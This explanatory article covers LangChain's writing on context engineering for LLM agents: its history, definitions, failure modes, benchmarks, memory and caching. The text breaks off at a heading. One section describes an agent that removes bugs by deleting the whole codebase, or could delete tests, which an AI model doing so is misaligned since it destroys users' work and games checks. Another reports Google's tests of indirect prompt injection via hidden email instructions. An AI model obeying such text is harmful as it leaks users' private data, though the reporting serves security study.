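# LangChain's writing on context engineering for LLM agents

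## What LangChain means by context engineering and where the term came from

Context engineering is the design of the system that determines what information a language model receives at each step of a task, and in what form. The term became popular among software developers in June 2025, and LangChain, a company that makes software for building AI agents, adopted it almost immediately. LangChain argued that agents fail mostly because the model is given the wrong information, and that supplying the right information is the most important skill for an agent builder.

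Harrison Chase co-founded LangChain and runs it. The company began with an open-source framework of the same name, which lets developers connect models to tools and swap one model for another. LangGraph is its framework for building an agent as a set of defined steps that share a state object, a record every step can read and change. LangSmith is the company's commercial product for recording, inspecting and evaluating what agents do.

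### The agent loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a short word or part of one. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account in one call. Everything in the window for a given call is context: instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved facts, descriptions of the available tools, and those tools' results.

Tool results make agents awkward to work with. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The software sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model returns a request to use one, such as a web search. The software runs the search, adds the result to the transcript, and calls the model again with the whole transcript. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of another request. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything from step 3 that matters at step 4 has to be in the text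 it receives at step 4.

The totals grow quickly. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each search returns 5,000. The twentieth call contains 97,000 tokens, and over the twenty calls the model has read 990,000, most of it material it had already read. Lance Martin, who worked at LangChain in 2025, had this problem when he let a research agent search the web freely. He recalled in Chroma's *Lance Martin on the Current State of Agents* (2026) that a single run used hundreds of thousands of tokens and cost about $3. Software can cache the unchanged part of the transcript, which makes rereading it cheaper and faster, but the window still fills up.

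Chase described a second difficulty in Sequoia Capital's early 2026 podcast *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*. Nobody knows in advance what an agent's context will be at step 14, since any of the 13 earlier steps could have pulled in anything. Developers making a single call know exactly what the model will read, because their own code put it there.

### Who coined the term

Accounts of this disagree, and the popular ones are mostly wrong.

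The prompt engineer Riley Goodside made the earliest recorded use of the term in early 2023, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*, but it doesn't seem to have caught on then. Dex Horthy, founder of HumanLayer, a startup that makes tools for working with coding agents, says in his speaker biography for AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe that he coined the term in April 2025. That is his own account, but he was certainly early. AI Makerspace's *Context Engineering for Agents* cites his June 3 conference talk and quotes him as saying that "everything that makes agents good is context engineering."

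About ten days later, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents." Its author was Walden Yan, whom jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) identifies as Cognition's co-founder and chief product officer. On June 15, Kellogg's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* (2025) credited Cognition with coining the term. A day later, Chase (2025) wrote in *How and when to build multi-agent systems* that Cognition's post "introduces the term."

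Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, only afterward posted that he really liked the term. Manning's *Context Engineering*, a book in progress, credits Lütke with coining it on June 19. The contemporary note *"Context Engineering" > "Prompt Engineering"* (2025) dates the post to June 18, a difference probably due to time zones. The coinage claim is more doubtful, since people don't usually announce that they like a term they have just invented. Lütke did define the term, as "providing all the context for the task to be plausibly solvable."

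Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI with a large following among developers, endorsed the term on June 25, according to Moda Labs' *Context Engineering*. His widely quoted definition is the "delicate art and science of filling the context window with just the right ..." Chase had published his own definition on June 23, so Karpathy cannot have coined the term. Martin nonetheless told Chroma in January 2026 that Karpathy "kind of coined" it "sometime in the spring." The writer Drew Breunig was more accurate in July 2025, when he wrote in *Why "Context Engineering" Matters* that Karpathy had "knighted" the term.

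Chase said that his definition built on recent remarks by Lütke, Yan and Ankur Goyal, who runs the evaluation company Braintrust. He took his header image from Horthy and recommended Horthy's guide, HumanLayer's *12 Factor Agents*, which warns that agents get lost in long contexts and keep retrying the same broken approach. He also acknowledged that the idea wasn't new, and that agent builders had been doing this for a year or two without a name for it.

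### Chase's definition

In *The rise of "context engineering"* (2025), Chase defined context engineering as building dynamic systems that give a model the right information and tools, in the right format, so that it "can plausibly accomplish the task." He then explained each part of the definition. For example, suppose a user tells an agent to move tomorrow's meeting with Ana to the afternoon.

The context has to come from several places (the developer's instructions, the user's request, the calendar, perhaps earlier conversations), so it takes a system to assemble it. The system is dynamic because the calendar changes from day to day, which fixed text can't reflect. The right information includes which Ana the user means. The right tools include one that can change a calendar entry, because information alone can't move the meeting. Format matters too, because a short, clear error message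 from the calendar tool will help the model more than a page of raw data.

Plausibility is the most useful part in practice. Chase had the developer ask whether the model could be expected to do the job with exactly the text and tools it was given. If not, the context needs fixing. If so, and the agent still failed, the model made the mistake and a different remedy is needed. The word "plausibly" came from Lütke, and Chase added the emphasis on tools and on a system that assembles everything afresh.

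Chase called prompt engineering, the older practice of wording requests so that a model answers well, a subset of context engineering. He argued that wording and arrangement still matter, but that the developer now has to write something that formats changing data properly every time, instead of polishing a prompt for one set of inputs. He was unsure whether the standing instructions that tell an agent how to behave count as prompt engineering or context engineering, and settled on "a bit of both."

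One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, argued that if the "right" information is whatever makes the model answer correctly, the definition is empty and developers are still working by trial and error, as they did with prompts.

There is something to this, since even the most formal definition available treats the "right" context as whatever works. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed more than 1,400 papers, writes the context as C = A(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ). The c's are instructions, retrieved knowledge, tool definitions, memories, the current state of things, and the user's request, and A is the function that assembles them. Context engineering is then the search for the set of functions (for retrieving, selecting and assembling) that yields the highest expected reward across a distribution of tasks,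 while keeping the length of C within the window's limit. Reward measures how well the output matches an ideal answer.

But the formula also shows that a context engineer is looking for a procedure that has to produce good strings for tasks nobody has seen yet, rather than for a single string, as a prompt engineer is. The difference is real but one of degree, since a prompt template with blanks was already a small procedure.

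### The July post and its four groups

On July 2, 2025, LangChain followed up with a longer piece, *Context Engineering*, signed by "The LangChain Team." Much of the thinking in it seems to be Martin's. Moda Labs credit him with the four-group scheme, and the show notes for his Latent Space podcast episode, *Context Engineering for Agents*, link to a post on his own site with June 23 in its URL.

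The July post starts from a comparison that it takes from Karpathy. A language model is like a computer's processor, and the context window is like its RAM, the small working memory that holds whatever the processor is using right now. An operating system keeps moving things in and out of RAM, and context engineering does the same job for the window. (The comparison breaks down in one place. A computer reads its memory just as accurately when the memory is nearly full, and a language model often doesn't.) LangChain then sorted the techniques into four groups:

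- Write: save information outside the window so that the agent can use it later.
- Select: bring information into the window when a step calls for it.
- Compress: keep only the tokens that the task requires.
- Isolate: split context up, for example among several agents with a window each.

"Write" is the confusing one, since writing context means putting it somewhere other than the context window.

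Others were classifying context engineering techniques in similar ways that summer. In late June, Breunig had published one post on how long contexts fail and another on how to fix them. A commenter on Hacker News listed the fixes as tool loadout, context quarantine, pruning, summarization and offloading, all of which fit fairly easily into LangChain's groups. Manus, a startup with a popular general-purpose agent, focused on cost and speed. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, described the company's early choice between training its own model and relying on frontier models' ability to learn from context. Manus chose the second, and TechNode's *Manus explains China exit and global shift, highlights open-source agent approach* (2025) reported that it was keeping to that approach. Mei and colleagues divided the field differently, into retrieving and generating context, processing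 it, and managing it.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, then published *Effective context engineering for AI agents* in September. It called context engineering the "natural progression" of prompt engineering and advised builders to aim for the smallest set of useful tokens that makes the desired outcome most likely, a target that LangChain's definition lacks. Its main techniques were fetching data when needed, taking notes, summarizing and using subagents, which are LangChain's four groups under different names.

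LangChain took the term from Cognition or Horthy, part of the definition from Lütke and the memory comparison from Karpathy. Many of its examples came from Anthropic and Cognition. LangChain added a classification short enough to remember and matched each group to software a developer could install. The classification has since appeared in Manning's book, where context is "selected, written, compressed, and isolated." The definition in Schmid's *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025) is nearly the same as Chase's.

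### "A month-long skill"

Many developers were dismissive of the term. Von Csefalvay (2025), in *The Snowmobile Symptom*, called the buzzword "more confession than innovation." In the Hacker News thread that followed Karpathy's endorsement, one commenter called context engineering "a month-long skill" that would then disappear. Another complained that the trend consisted of a post by a famous executive, an approving repost and a round of write-ups. The most substantive complaint in the thread was that better models would soon handle thousands of tools and very long contexts on their own. Anything built around the current limits would then become outdated like LangChain's original framework, "built for GPT-3, made obsolete by GPT-3.5."

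Breunig answered the sceptics in July at an event LangChain hosted, where Martin also spoke. He argued that a successful buzzword names an experience people already share. Model makers had spent 2024 competing over context window size, but builders had found that huge windows didn't solve their problems and had separately worked out their own tactics. The term gave them a way to discuss what they had learned. He said that within a month "context engineering" had reached more than a quarter of the search volume of "prompt engineering," whereas a marketing buzzword would spike and fall.

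The search figure was weak evidence, because one month of growth could also be the start of a brief spike. Later use is much better evidence, and it supports Breunig. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, was still using the term in February 2026, and described rapid growth in the options for configuring what a coding agent reads. Breunig was by then writing a handbook on the subject for O'Reilly, which gives him a stake in whether the term lasts. Willison (2025), a programmer whose blog many developers follow, had predicted the previous June that the term would stick because people would guess its meaning roughly right, whereas they took "prompt engineering" for a pretentious way of saying "typing into a chatbot."

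In 2026 a competing term, harness engineering, came into use. A harness is the software around a model that runs the loop, executes tools and manages context. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, recalled that nobody at a Thoughtworks retreat early that year had heard of the term, but by July it had its own session. The discussion there about guiding a model was still mostly about context management, and one attendee was keeping an instruction file under 200 lines for that reason. Chase told VentureBeat in early 2026 that harness engineering is an extension of context engineering, which he summarized as asking what the model is seeing.

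The complaint about better models holds up better than the one about buzzwords, though a good deal of the work had not moved into the model. In the same interview, Chase said that harnesses were giving the model more control over its own context. But he told Sequoia Capital that compaction, which means shortening a transcript that has grown too long, was still very manual. The harness's author decided how to do it, and few people used Anthropic's option of letting the model choose when to compact.

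### What LangChain sells

Both of LangChain's posts end by recommending its products. Chase's closes with sections on LangGraph and LangSmith, which he called "perfectly built to enable context engineering." He also argued that the ready-made abstractions in most other agent frameworks can stop a developer from changing what goes into the model. The July post returns to its four groups and names LangGraph features for each. LangChain later raised $125 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, to build a platform for what it calls agent engineering.

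LangChain has a commercial interest in the claim that most failures come from context, because it sells LangSmith, a tool that developers can use to record the model's input. That doesn't make the claim false, and Cognition and Manus, which sell finished agents and no such tool, reached much the same view of the importance of context. But although the July post tells readers to test whether context engineering helps or hurts their agent, and suggests using LangSmith to do so, neither post reports a test that LangChain ran itself.

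## Why LangChain blames missing or bad context for agent failures

The plausibility question in Chase's definition separates failures caused by a model that isn't good enough from those caused by unsuitable context. He thought unsuitable context was already the more common cause, especially as models improved.

It makes sense that if models get better and developers don't, developers will be to blame for a larger share of the remaining failures. But Chase gave no count of failures, so the claim that context is usually at fault is his impression as an experienced builder. He also listed only missing information and bad formatting as ways for context to be bad, leaving out too much information.

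Nick Huang included that possibility in a later post on LangChain's blog. Huang (2025), in *How agents can use filesystems for context engineering*, repeated Chase's diagnosis and turned the context half of it into something a developer can check. The developer compares the context the agent needs, the context available to it, and the context it actually retrieves. Suppose a customer support agent needs one page of documentation to answer a question. There are three ways for this to go wrong:

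- Nobody has indexed the page, so the agent can't find it.
- The page is in the index, but the agent doesn't retrieve it.
- The agent retrieves 100 pages when it needed one.

The scheme is useful because each has a different fix. Huang treated the 100 pages mainly as a waste of time and tokens, but noted that performance also degrades. There is a good deal of evidence that the harm goes beyond waste.

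### Four ways for context to go wrong

Breunig, in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, had already divided the harm into four kinds, which LangChain adopted in its July 2025 post:

- Poisoning: a hallucination or other error gets into the context, and the model keeps referring to it.
- Distraction: the context grows so long that the model over-relies on it and neglects what it learned in training.
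- Confusion: the model makes use of superfluous material, and its answer suffers.
- Clash: new information or tools conflict with something already in the context.

Breunig's main evidence came from a video game livestream, a single failed query and one very large experiment.

The examples of context poisoning and context distraction both come from the livestream in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, set this up in spring 2025, and Google described the results in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on the model. Zhang's harness translated the game into text, kept a list of goals in the context, and replaced the history of actions with a summary every 100 turns. False information in the goals or summaries could therefore stay there for a long time.

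In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes, the guard wants tea. Gemini had learned the plot of the remakes in training and spent "many, many hours" looking for tea, which Pokémon Blue doesn't contain. Google's researchers used the term "context poisoning" for an especially bad form of this fixation, in which misinformation had spread through Gemini's goals and summaries and took very long to undo.

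The tea error is an awkward example for Chase's diagnosis because it came from the model's training, yet it was addressed by changing the context. For the second run, the model was instructed to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This seems to have prevented several hallucinations, though it may also have kept the model from using some useful knowledge.

Distraction is nearly the opposite problem. When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. This observation, which Google's researchers called anecdotal, came from one agent playing one game, with no controlled comparison. But it got Breunig interested in long contexts, as he recalled in Chroma's *Drew Breunig on the Origins of Context Engineering* (2025). The same *Gemini 2.5* report has firmer figures on long inputs. On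 a test of retrieving the right passage from among eight similar ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.0% with inputs averaging up to 128,000 tokens and 16.4% at a million.

The example for confusion is much weaker than it sounds. *Less is More* (Paramanayakam, Karatzas and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model that failed to plot some image captions when given descriptions of 46 tools, but succeeded with 19, even though all 46 had fitted in its context window. This was one query on one model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to run on a small device, and the paper presented it as an illustration. Compression had already hurt the model badly, cutting its success rate on a general test of tool use from 63% to 40%. Breunig had broader support from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, on which he reported that every model did worse with more than one tool.

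Clash has the best evidence of these failures. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several turns. One was a problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. The correct answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will answer three, and that wrong answer stays in the transcript.

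Performance fell by an average of 39% when instructions were spread over several turns, across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, kept 98.1% of its score on the original instructions when all the pieces arrived in one message, but only 64.1% when they arrived over several turns. Nearly all of o3's loss therefore came from spreading the instructions over a conversation, rather than from splitting them up. Breunig reported the two percentages as o3's scores, but they are relative to its score on the original instructions.

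Most of the loss was in reliability. The models' best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early and then relied too much on their own wrong answers. In a follow-up on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with all the pieces in one message and 59.1 with the pieces spread across several. When the simulated user restated everything at the end of the longer conversation, GPT-4o scored 76.6. It had all the information by then, so the remaining gap of about 14 points is a fair estimate of how much the earlier messages still in its context lowered its score.

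This strongly supports Chase, since the model stayed the same and only the context changed. Laban and colleagues instead argued that models should handle conversations properly themselves. They named LangChain as an example of software that might manage conversations for a model, but found that simply repeating the user's messages recovered only part of the loss. Their study was limited to English tasks with analytical answers, and a language model played the user. The researchers thought real conversations would probably go worse, because their simulated user always eventually supplied everything needed.

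Breunig's categories overlap a good deal. He presented this experiment as evidence of clash, then attributed the result to "Context Confusion," because early wrong answers stay in the context and influence the final one. But he also defines poisoning as an error that stays in the context and keeps influencing the model. Google's researchers thought poisoning was closely related to the repetition that Breunig calls distraction. The four names are useful for describing what a developer sees in a transcript, but they don't describe four separate mechanisms.

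In security, "poisoning" can also mean that an attacker planted the text on purpose. Google tested a case of this, usually called indirect prompt injection, by having Gemini summarize an email that contained hidden instructions to send private information to the attacker. The most effective version of one automated attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 63.8% of 500 test scenarios. Gemini's mistake about the tea involved no attacker, so a developer who guards only against hostile text won't catch errors like it.

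### Context rot

Each of Breunig's four failures involves something specific in the context: an error, a repetitive history, an unneeded tool, or a contradiction. Context rot is the more general decline in a model's reliability as its input grows longer. The standard reference is Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models. Chroma makes a search database for AI applications, so it benefits if developers retrieve context selectively.

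Longer tasks are usually harder, which makes the effect of length difficult to isolate. Chroma therefore kept the question and its answer fixed and varied only the amount of surrounding text. Performance fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the answer was less similar in meaning to the question. Adding sentences that resembled the answer but didn't answer the question lowered performance further. For example, when the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, even one added sentence about advice from a college professor had this effect.

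Chroma also ran a more practical comparison, using 306 questions about past chats. Models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model family did better with the short version. In one case, the full history contained the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, but Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't provide them.

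Chroma's researchers could not explain the decline. The amount of text is evidently not the only cause, because models found the answer more easily when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays.

### What has improved since 2025

The models in those studies are now old, and later tests show uneven progress. Laban's team repeated its experiment on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average drop of 33%, down from 39%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge update* reports that Gemini's score on a benchmark of multi-turn conversations nearly doubled from its earliest to its latest generation, to 65.67. But GPT-5.1 Thinking gained just 0.22 points over its predecessor.

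Long tasks were still a serious problem for agents at the start of 2026. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) built simulated services such as email, calendars and online shops, and gave agents 15 kinds of task in them. They kept the instructions the same while increasing the amount of information in the environment, measured in tokens an agent would have to read.

| Tasks completed (%) | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
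|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Context rot doesn't account for all of these steep declines. A bigger shop also takes more searching, so the work grew along with the text. Claude's window held only 200,000 tokens, and the software discarded the oldest material when a run exceeded that.

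In the transcripts, Zeng and colleagues saw agents overlook evidence in one of two sources, ignore instructions about format, and stop exploring too soon. One agent fetched the first 100 products from a shop with more than 200, found no match, and concluded that there wasn't one. Another correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. Context poisoning starts with this kind of error, which the agent made even though its context contained the correct reading.

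Breunig was still using the same four categories in October 2026. In *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026), a talk to agent developers, his favorite example of poisoning was still Gemini's tea. He argued that context engineering won't become obsolete, because even highly intelligent people struggle to give one another clear instructions. This is a good argument that missing information will remain a problem, but a weaker one about context rot, which is a defect in how models read and could in principle go away. Breunig also said he turns off chatbots' memory feature because it mixes up his work with a project he is doing with his son.

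Long tasks and scattered instructions still caused trouble in 2026, though the clearest improvement was in code. Tool confusion has probably declined the most, because the well-known example of it used a small, compressed model, and larger models had become better at ignoring irrelevant material by 2025. None of these studies measured how often context poisoning happens.

### Changing the harness and keeping the model

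One way to test Chase's diagnosis is to keep the model fixed and change everything around it. LangChain did this in early 2026 with its own coding agent, built on Deep Agents, the company's open-source harness. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex throughout and tested the agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, reported that the score rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, a gain of about 12 tasks. This moved the agent from just outside the top 30 on the leaderboard into the top 5.

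Some of the changes were clearly context engineering. The harness gave the model a map of its directories and the available tools, a notice that automated tests would grade its work, and warnings when time was running short. Other changes are harder to classify. The agent's most common failure was to write a solution, reread it, decide it looked fine and stop. LangChain added instructions to run tests and a check that made the agent verify its work before finishing. It also added a warning for agents that kept editing the same file, because some had tried small variations of one broken approach more than ten times.

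The reasoning budget, the amount of computation the model could spend thinking before it acted, also affected the score. At the highest setting throughout, the agent ran out of time on many tasks and scored 53.9%. One setting lower, it scored 63.6%, even though this change added no information to the context. Trivedy didn't report how much each of the other changes contributed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better context. LangChain also developed the changes by studying failures on the same benchmark it used for the score, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work.

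NVIDIA got a much smaller gain when it tuned Deep Agents for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, going from 94 to 96 tests passed out of 127. The main fix was a notice telling the model to keep reading when a file continued past the first page, which addressed a mistake much like the one with the 100 products. The notice fixed all three failing tests of that kind, so at least one other test must have gone from passing to failing.

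Performance also changed a great deal when Google kept the Pokémon harness fixed and changed the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed at pathfinding problems simpler than the ones 2.5 Pro solved.

Chase's two causes therefore overlap. If an agent never tests its code, a better model might fix the problem, but a good instruction can fix it too. Trivedy expected models to improve enough to make many of these fixes unnecessary. Fixing a failure with better context doesn't show that bad context caused it. Still, the diagnosis is good advice about where to look first, because most developers can change a frontier model's context quickly but can't retrain the model. Nobody has shown that the diagnosis is right about how often each cause occurs.

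### The deleted codebase

By late 2026, some engineers were telling Chase that all the hard problems in building agents were solved. In *New context engineering challenges in late 2026*, published on November 2, Chase (2026) partly agreed. Developers had settled on much the same techniques: summarizing long threads, moving large tool results out of the context window, loading instructions and tools only when needed, giving subagents their own contexts, and letting the agent work through a command line.

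The unsolved problems came from a newer kind of agent, which runs in the background and works toward a goal without waiting for instructions. Such an agent has to be proactive without sending its user too many notifications. Its memory has to keep what will matter later and leave out trivial details. Asynchronous work is difficult because the main agent should stay responsive while slower tools and subagents run, and the harness needs a way to notify the main agent when they finish, even if it is paused for a person's approval. Tracking a goal over a long period means trying new experiments instead of repeating old ones, a problem Gemini had when playing Pokémon.

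Most of this still fits the original diagnosis, since somebody has to decide what the model sees and when. The last problem on Chase's list, alignment, fits less easily. His example is an agent that is told to remove all the bugs from a codebase and does so by deleting the codebase.

Missing context seems a weak explanation here, even though the user never said that the software had to keep working. No human programmer would need to be told, and a model that can write software has surely learned what people want it for. Stating the requirement might not help much either, because the agent could delete only the features that had bugs, or the tests that revealed them. Chase himself wrote that users will find it very hard to set goals that agents can't cheat.

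A weak model isn't a much better explanation. Chase originally argued that model faults would account for fewer failures as models improved, but a more capable agent may be better at finding loopholes in a badly stated goal. "Not good enough" can describe a skilled, well-informed agent that does the wrong thing only if the phrase no longer means a lack of ability. Both of Chase's causes assume that the agent is trying to do what its user wants, and the agent that deleted the codebase was not.

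## Storing information outside the context window and retrieving it

An agent often comes across information long before it needs it. Two of LangChain's four groups, write and select, deal with this. Write saves information outside the context window, and select brings it back when the agent needs it. Neither is much use alone, because the agent can retrieve only what was saved, and the model can't read saved information until it is retrieved.

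### Scratchpads and memories

A scratchpad holds an agent's notes during one task. According to LangChain's July 2025 post, a developer can build one by giving the agent a tool that writes to a file or by adding a field for notes to LangGraph's state object. LangGraph saves the state as the agent works, so a note from step 3 is still available at step 40. The post's example is Anthropic's research agent, which saves its plan at the start because the software truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens, which could remove the plan.

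Notes can also help when the agent hasn't lost any information from its context. Manus's agent used to keep a to-do list in a file and rewrite it as it worked. A typical task took about 50 tool calls, and Ji explained that rewriting the list put the plan back at the end of the context, where the model was less likely to overlook it. A few months later, Ji thought the rewriting had wasted a lot of turns.

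Memories last from one session to the next and can be facts about the user, instructions, or examples of good work. ChatGPT and the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf write them automatically. In Manus, the user has to approve them. For example, if a user says to deliver everything in Excel, a dialog box shows what the agent proposes to remember, and the user accepts or rejects it.

The easiest way to select memories is to load all of them every time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this with a file called CLAUDE.md, and Deep Agents does it with AGENTS.md. In its documentation, LangChain advises developers to keep such files short and put detailed instructions in skills. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of job. The agent always has a short description of each skill in its context and opens the rest only when a task needs it.

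Loading every memory works badly when the memories are numerous and personal. LangChain's example of memory selection going wrong came from Simon Willison, who gave ChatGPT a photo of a dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay," the California town where Willison lives. The memory feature also spoiled his test of how well a model could guess where a photo was taken. The model could have known the answer from earlier chats, so he had to start again.

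LangChain presented the unwanted sign as a case of ChatGPT fetching the wrong memory, but ChatGPT probably hadn't searched for anything. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) writes that ChatGPT seems to keep a detailed summary of the user's past conversations and insert it into every new one. If so, the problem came from loading everything, and a better search wouldn't have fixed it. Willison wanted memory that could be confined to a single project, a feature OpenAI released that August.

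Good selection can't fix a memory that has become false. In *Building Self-Correcting Memory in OpenWiki*, Francis (2026) pointed out that stored facts go stale when their sources change, and that the memory system often can't detect this. OpenWiki is LangChain's open-source program for compiling documents or code into a wiki that agents can read. It links each claim to the lines that support it and stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of those lines. When the lines change, the hash no longer matches, and a model checks the claim again.

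### What 50 tool results cost

Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls, each returning 10,000 tokens. The harness calls the model 51 times, once before each tool call and once for the final answer. If every result stays in the context window, the first model call contains no results, the second contains one, and the last contains all 50. In total, the model processes (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 50) × 10,000 = 12.75 million tokens of results, although the tools returned only 500,000.

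If the harness instead saves each result to a file and leaves a 200-token pointer in the transcript, with the file's name and a short description, the same sum gives 1,275 × 200 = 255,000 tokens, or 2% of the original total.

Storing results in files keeps an agent's context smaller only if the agent needs just a small part of most results, because opening a file in full puts all its text back into the context. Web search results often contain only a small part that the agent needs. In an example from Huang, the agent searches a saved 10,000-token result for keywords and reads only the relevant lines.

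Caching can greatly reduce the cost of running an agent. A model computes intermediate values for each token it reads, and the provider can store these for a while. If the next call begins with exactly the same text, the model can reuse them and resume from the first token that differs. Most of an agent's transcript stays the same between calls, so most of it can come from the cache. But if an early token changes, the model must recompute the values for everything after it. This is why Ji warned developers against putting the current time at the start of their instructions.

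Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists prices for Claude Fable 5.2 of $8 per million tokens of ordinary input, $10 per million tokens written to the cache, and $0.20 per million tokens read from it. In the illustration, writing 500,000 tokens to the cache once costs $5.00, and reading 12.25 million tokens from it costs $2.45.

| Cost of the tool results | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
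| Full results stay in the window | $102.00 | $7.45 |
| 200-token pointers | $2.04 | $0.15 |

These figures assume that each call comes soon enough after the last, since the cache expires after five minutes by default.

Saving money is therefore a weaker reason for offloading than it used to be. Cached tokens cost a tenth as much as uncached ones on Claude Sonnet when Ji wrote about caching in July 2025, and they cost a fortieth as much on Fable 5.2. But caching doesn't free any space in the window, which still holds 500,000 tokens of results by the last call. Ji said models start to degrade at roughly 128,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, a record of the webinar that Manus and LangChain held in October 2025.

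In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) found that caching cut the costs of a research agent built with Deep Agents by 41 to 80% across four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Every session began with 10,000 tokens of instructions, and most of the saving came from caching those, so the results are less informative about agents whose tool results are much longer than their instructions. Caching the whole context delayed GPT-4o's first token by about 9%, whereas caching only the instructions made it arrive 31% sooner.

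### Searching by meaning or by exact text

Semantic search finds text by its meaning. The software converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then converts the query the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. A search for "my car won't start" can find a page about flat batteries that never uses those words.

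The alternative is to search files with tools that programmers have used for decades. The command ls lists a directory, glob finds files whose names match a pattern, and grep finds lines containing an exact piece of text. Grep works well for an error code or the name of a function, but it will miss the page about flat batteries unless the agent searches for a word that appears on it.

Huang argued that file search can work better for code and technical reference pages, which often contain too little ordinary language for semantic search. Models are also trained specifically to navigate files, and directories are usually already organized sensibly. Huang still thought semantic search was useful and worked well alongside file search. LangChain's July post quoted Varun Mohan, then the chief executive of Windsurf, who had found semantic search less reliable as a codebase grew. Windsurf combined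 it with grep, a graph of relationships and a final step that ranks the results.

Manus doesn't build a search index because each session starts in a fresh virtual machine and users don't want to wait for indexing. Ji thought an agent searching a company's whole knowledge base would still need an index.

The few available tests suggest that grep does poorly on ordinary prose. The software company Taktile ran 24 queries over its 88-entry internal wiki, and grep's top three results included barely a fifth of the relevant entries. Asking a language model to judge which entries were relevant worked best, though that gets expensive with more than a few hundred entries. The test probably underestimates how well grep works for an agent, which can try another word when the first one fails.

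How stored information is written can matter as much as how the agent searches it. LangChain's *How to build evidence-grounded agent memory with OpenWiki and Graphs* describes a test on 111 synthetic insurance documents, many of which amended or overrode one another. One agent could only search the documents by keyword, while the other also had a wiki that OpenWiki had compiled from them. The wiki made the agent about five times as accurate on 50 questions that required connecting several documents, but on 80 simple lookups it made the agent slower and no more accurate. The fivefold gain is probably near the most a wiki can achieve, because LangChain was testing its own product, designed the documents to be hard to connect, and compared the wiki only against keyword search.

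### The threefold gain in choosing tools

Tool descriptions also take up space in the context window. Martin's *agent design* (2026) cites GitHub's MCP server, which has 35 tools whose definitions total about 26,000 tokens. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to outside services. An MCP server supplies the tools for one such service. In July 2025 LangChain recommended semantic search over tool descriptions, which its LangGraph Bigtool library provides, and said recent papers had found a threefold gain in tool selection accuracy.

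The figure comes from *RAG-MCP* by Gan and Sun (2025). They had one of Alibaba's Qwen models choose the right MCP server for web-search tasks, with 20 trials for each method. When the prompt contained every server's description, the model chose correctly 13.62% of the time. Filtering the list by keyword first raised this to 18.20%. Giving the model only the top result of a semantic search raised it to 43.13%, a little more than three times the baseline.

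This is much weaker evidence than "3-fold" suggests. The best method still failed more than half the time, and the test covered one model and one kind of task. It isn't clear how 20 trials could produce a score of 43.13%, because each trial should be worth five percentage points. The search also chose among servers rather than individual tools, and according to *MCP-Zero* (2025), RAG-MCP returns all the tools of the server it picks. In a separate stress test, Gan and Sun reported success rates above 90% with fewer than about 30 candidates and mostly failures beyond about 100. The search therefore did worst with very long lists of tools, where developers need it most.

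Later results are more encouraging. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), a search over 121 tools from five servers had a hit rate of 97.1% when it retrieved three tools. The hit rate measures how often the search found a suitable tool, but a model can still misuse the tool it gets.

### Manus's objection

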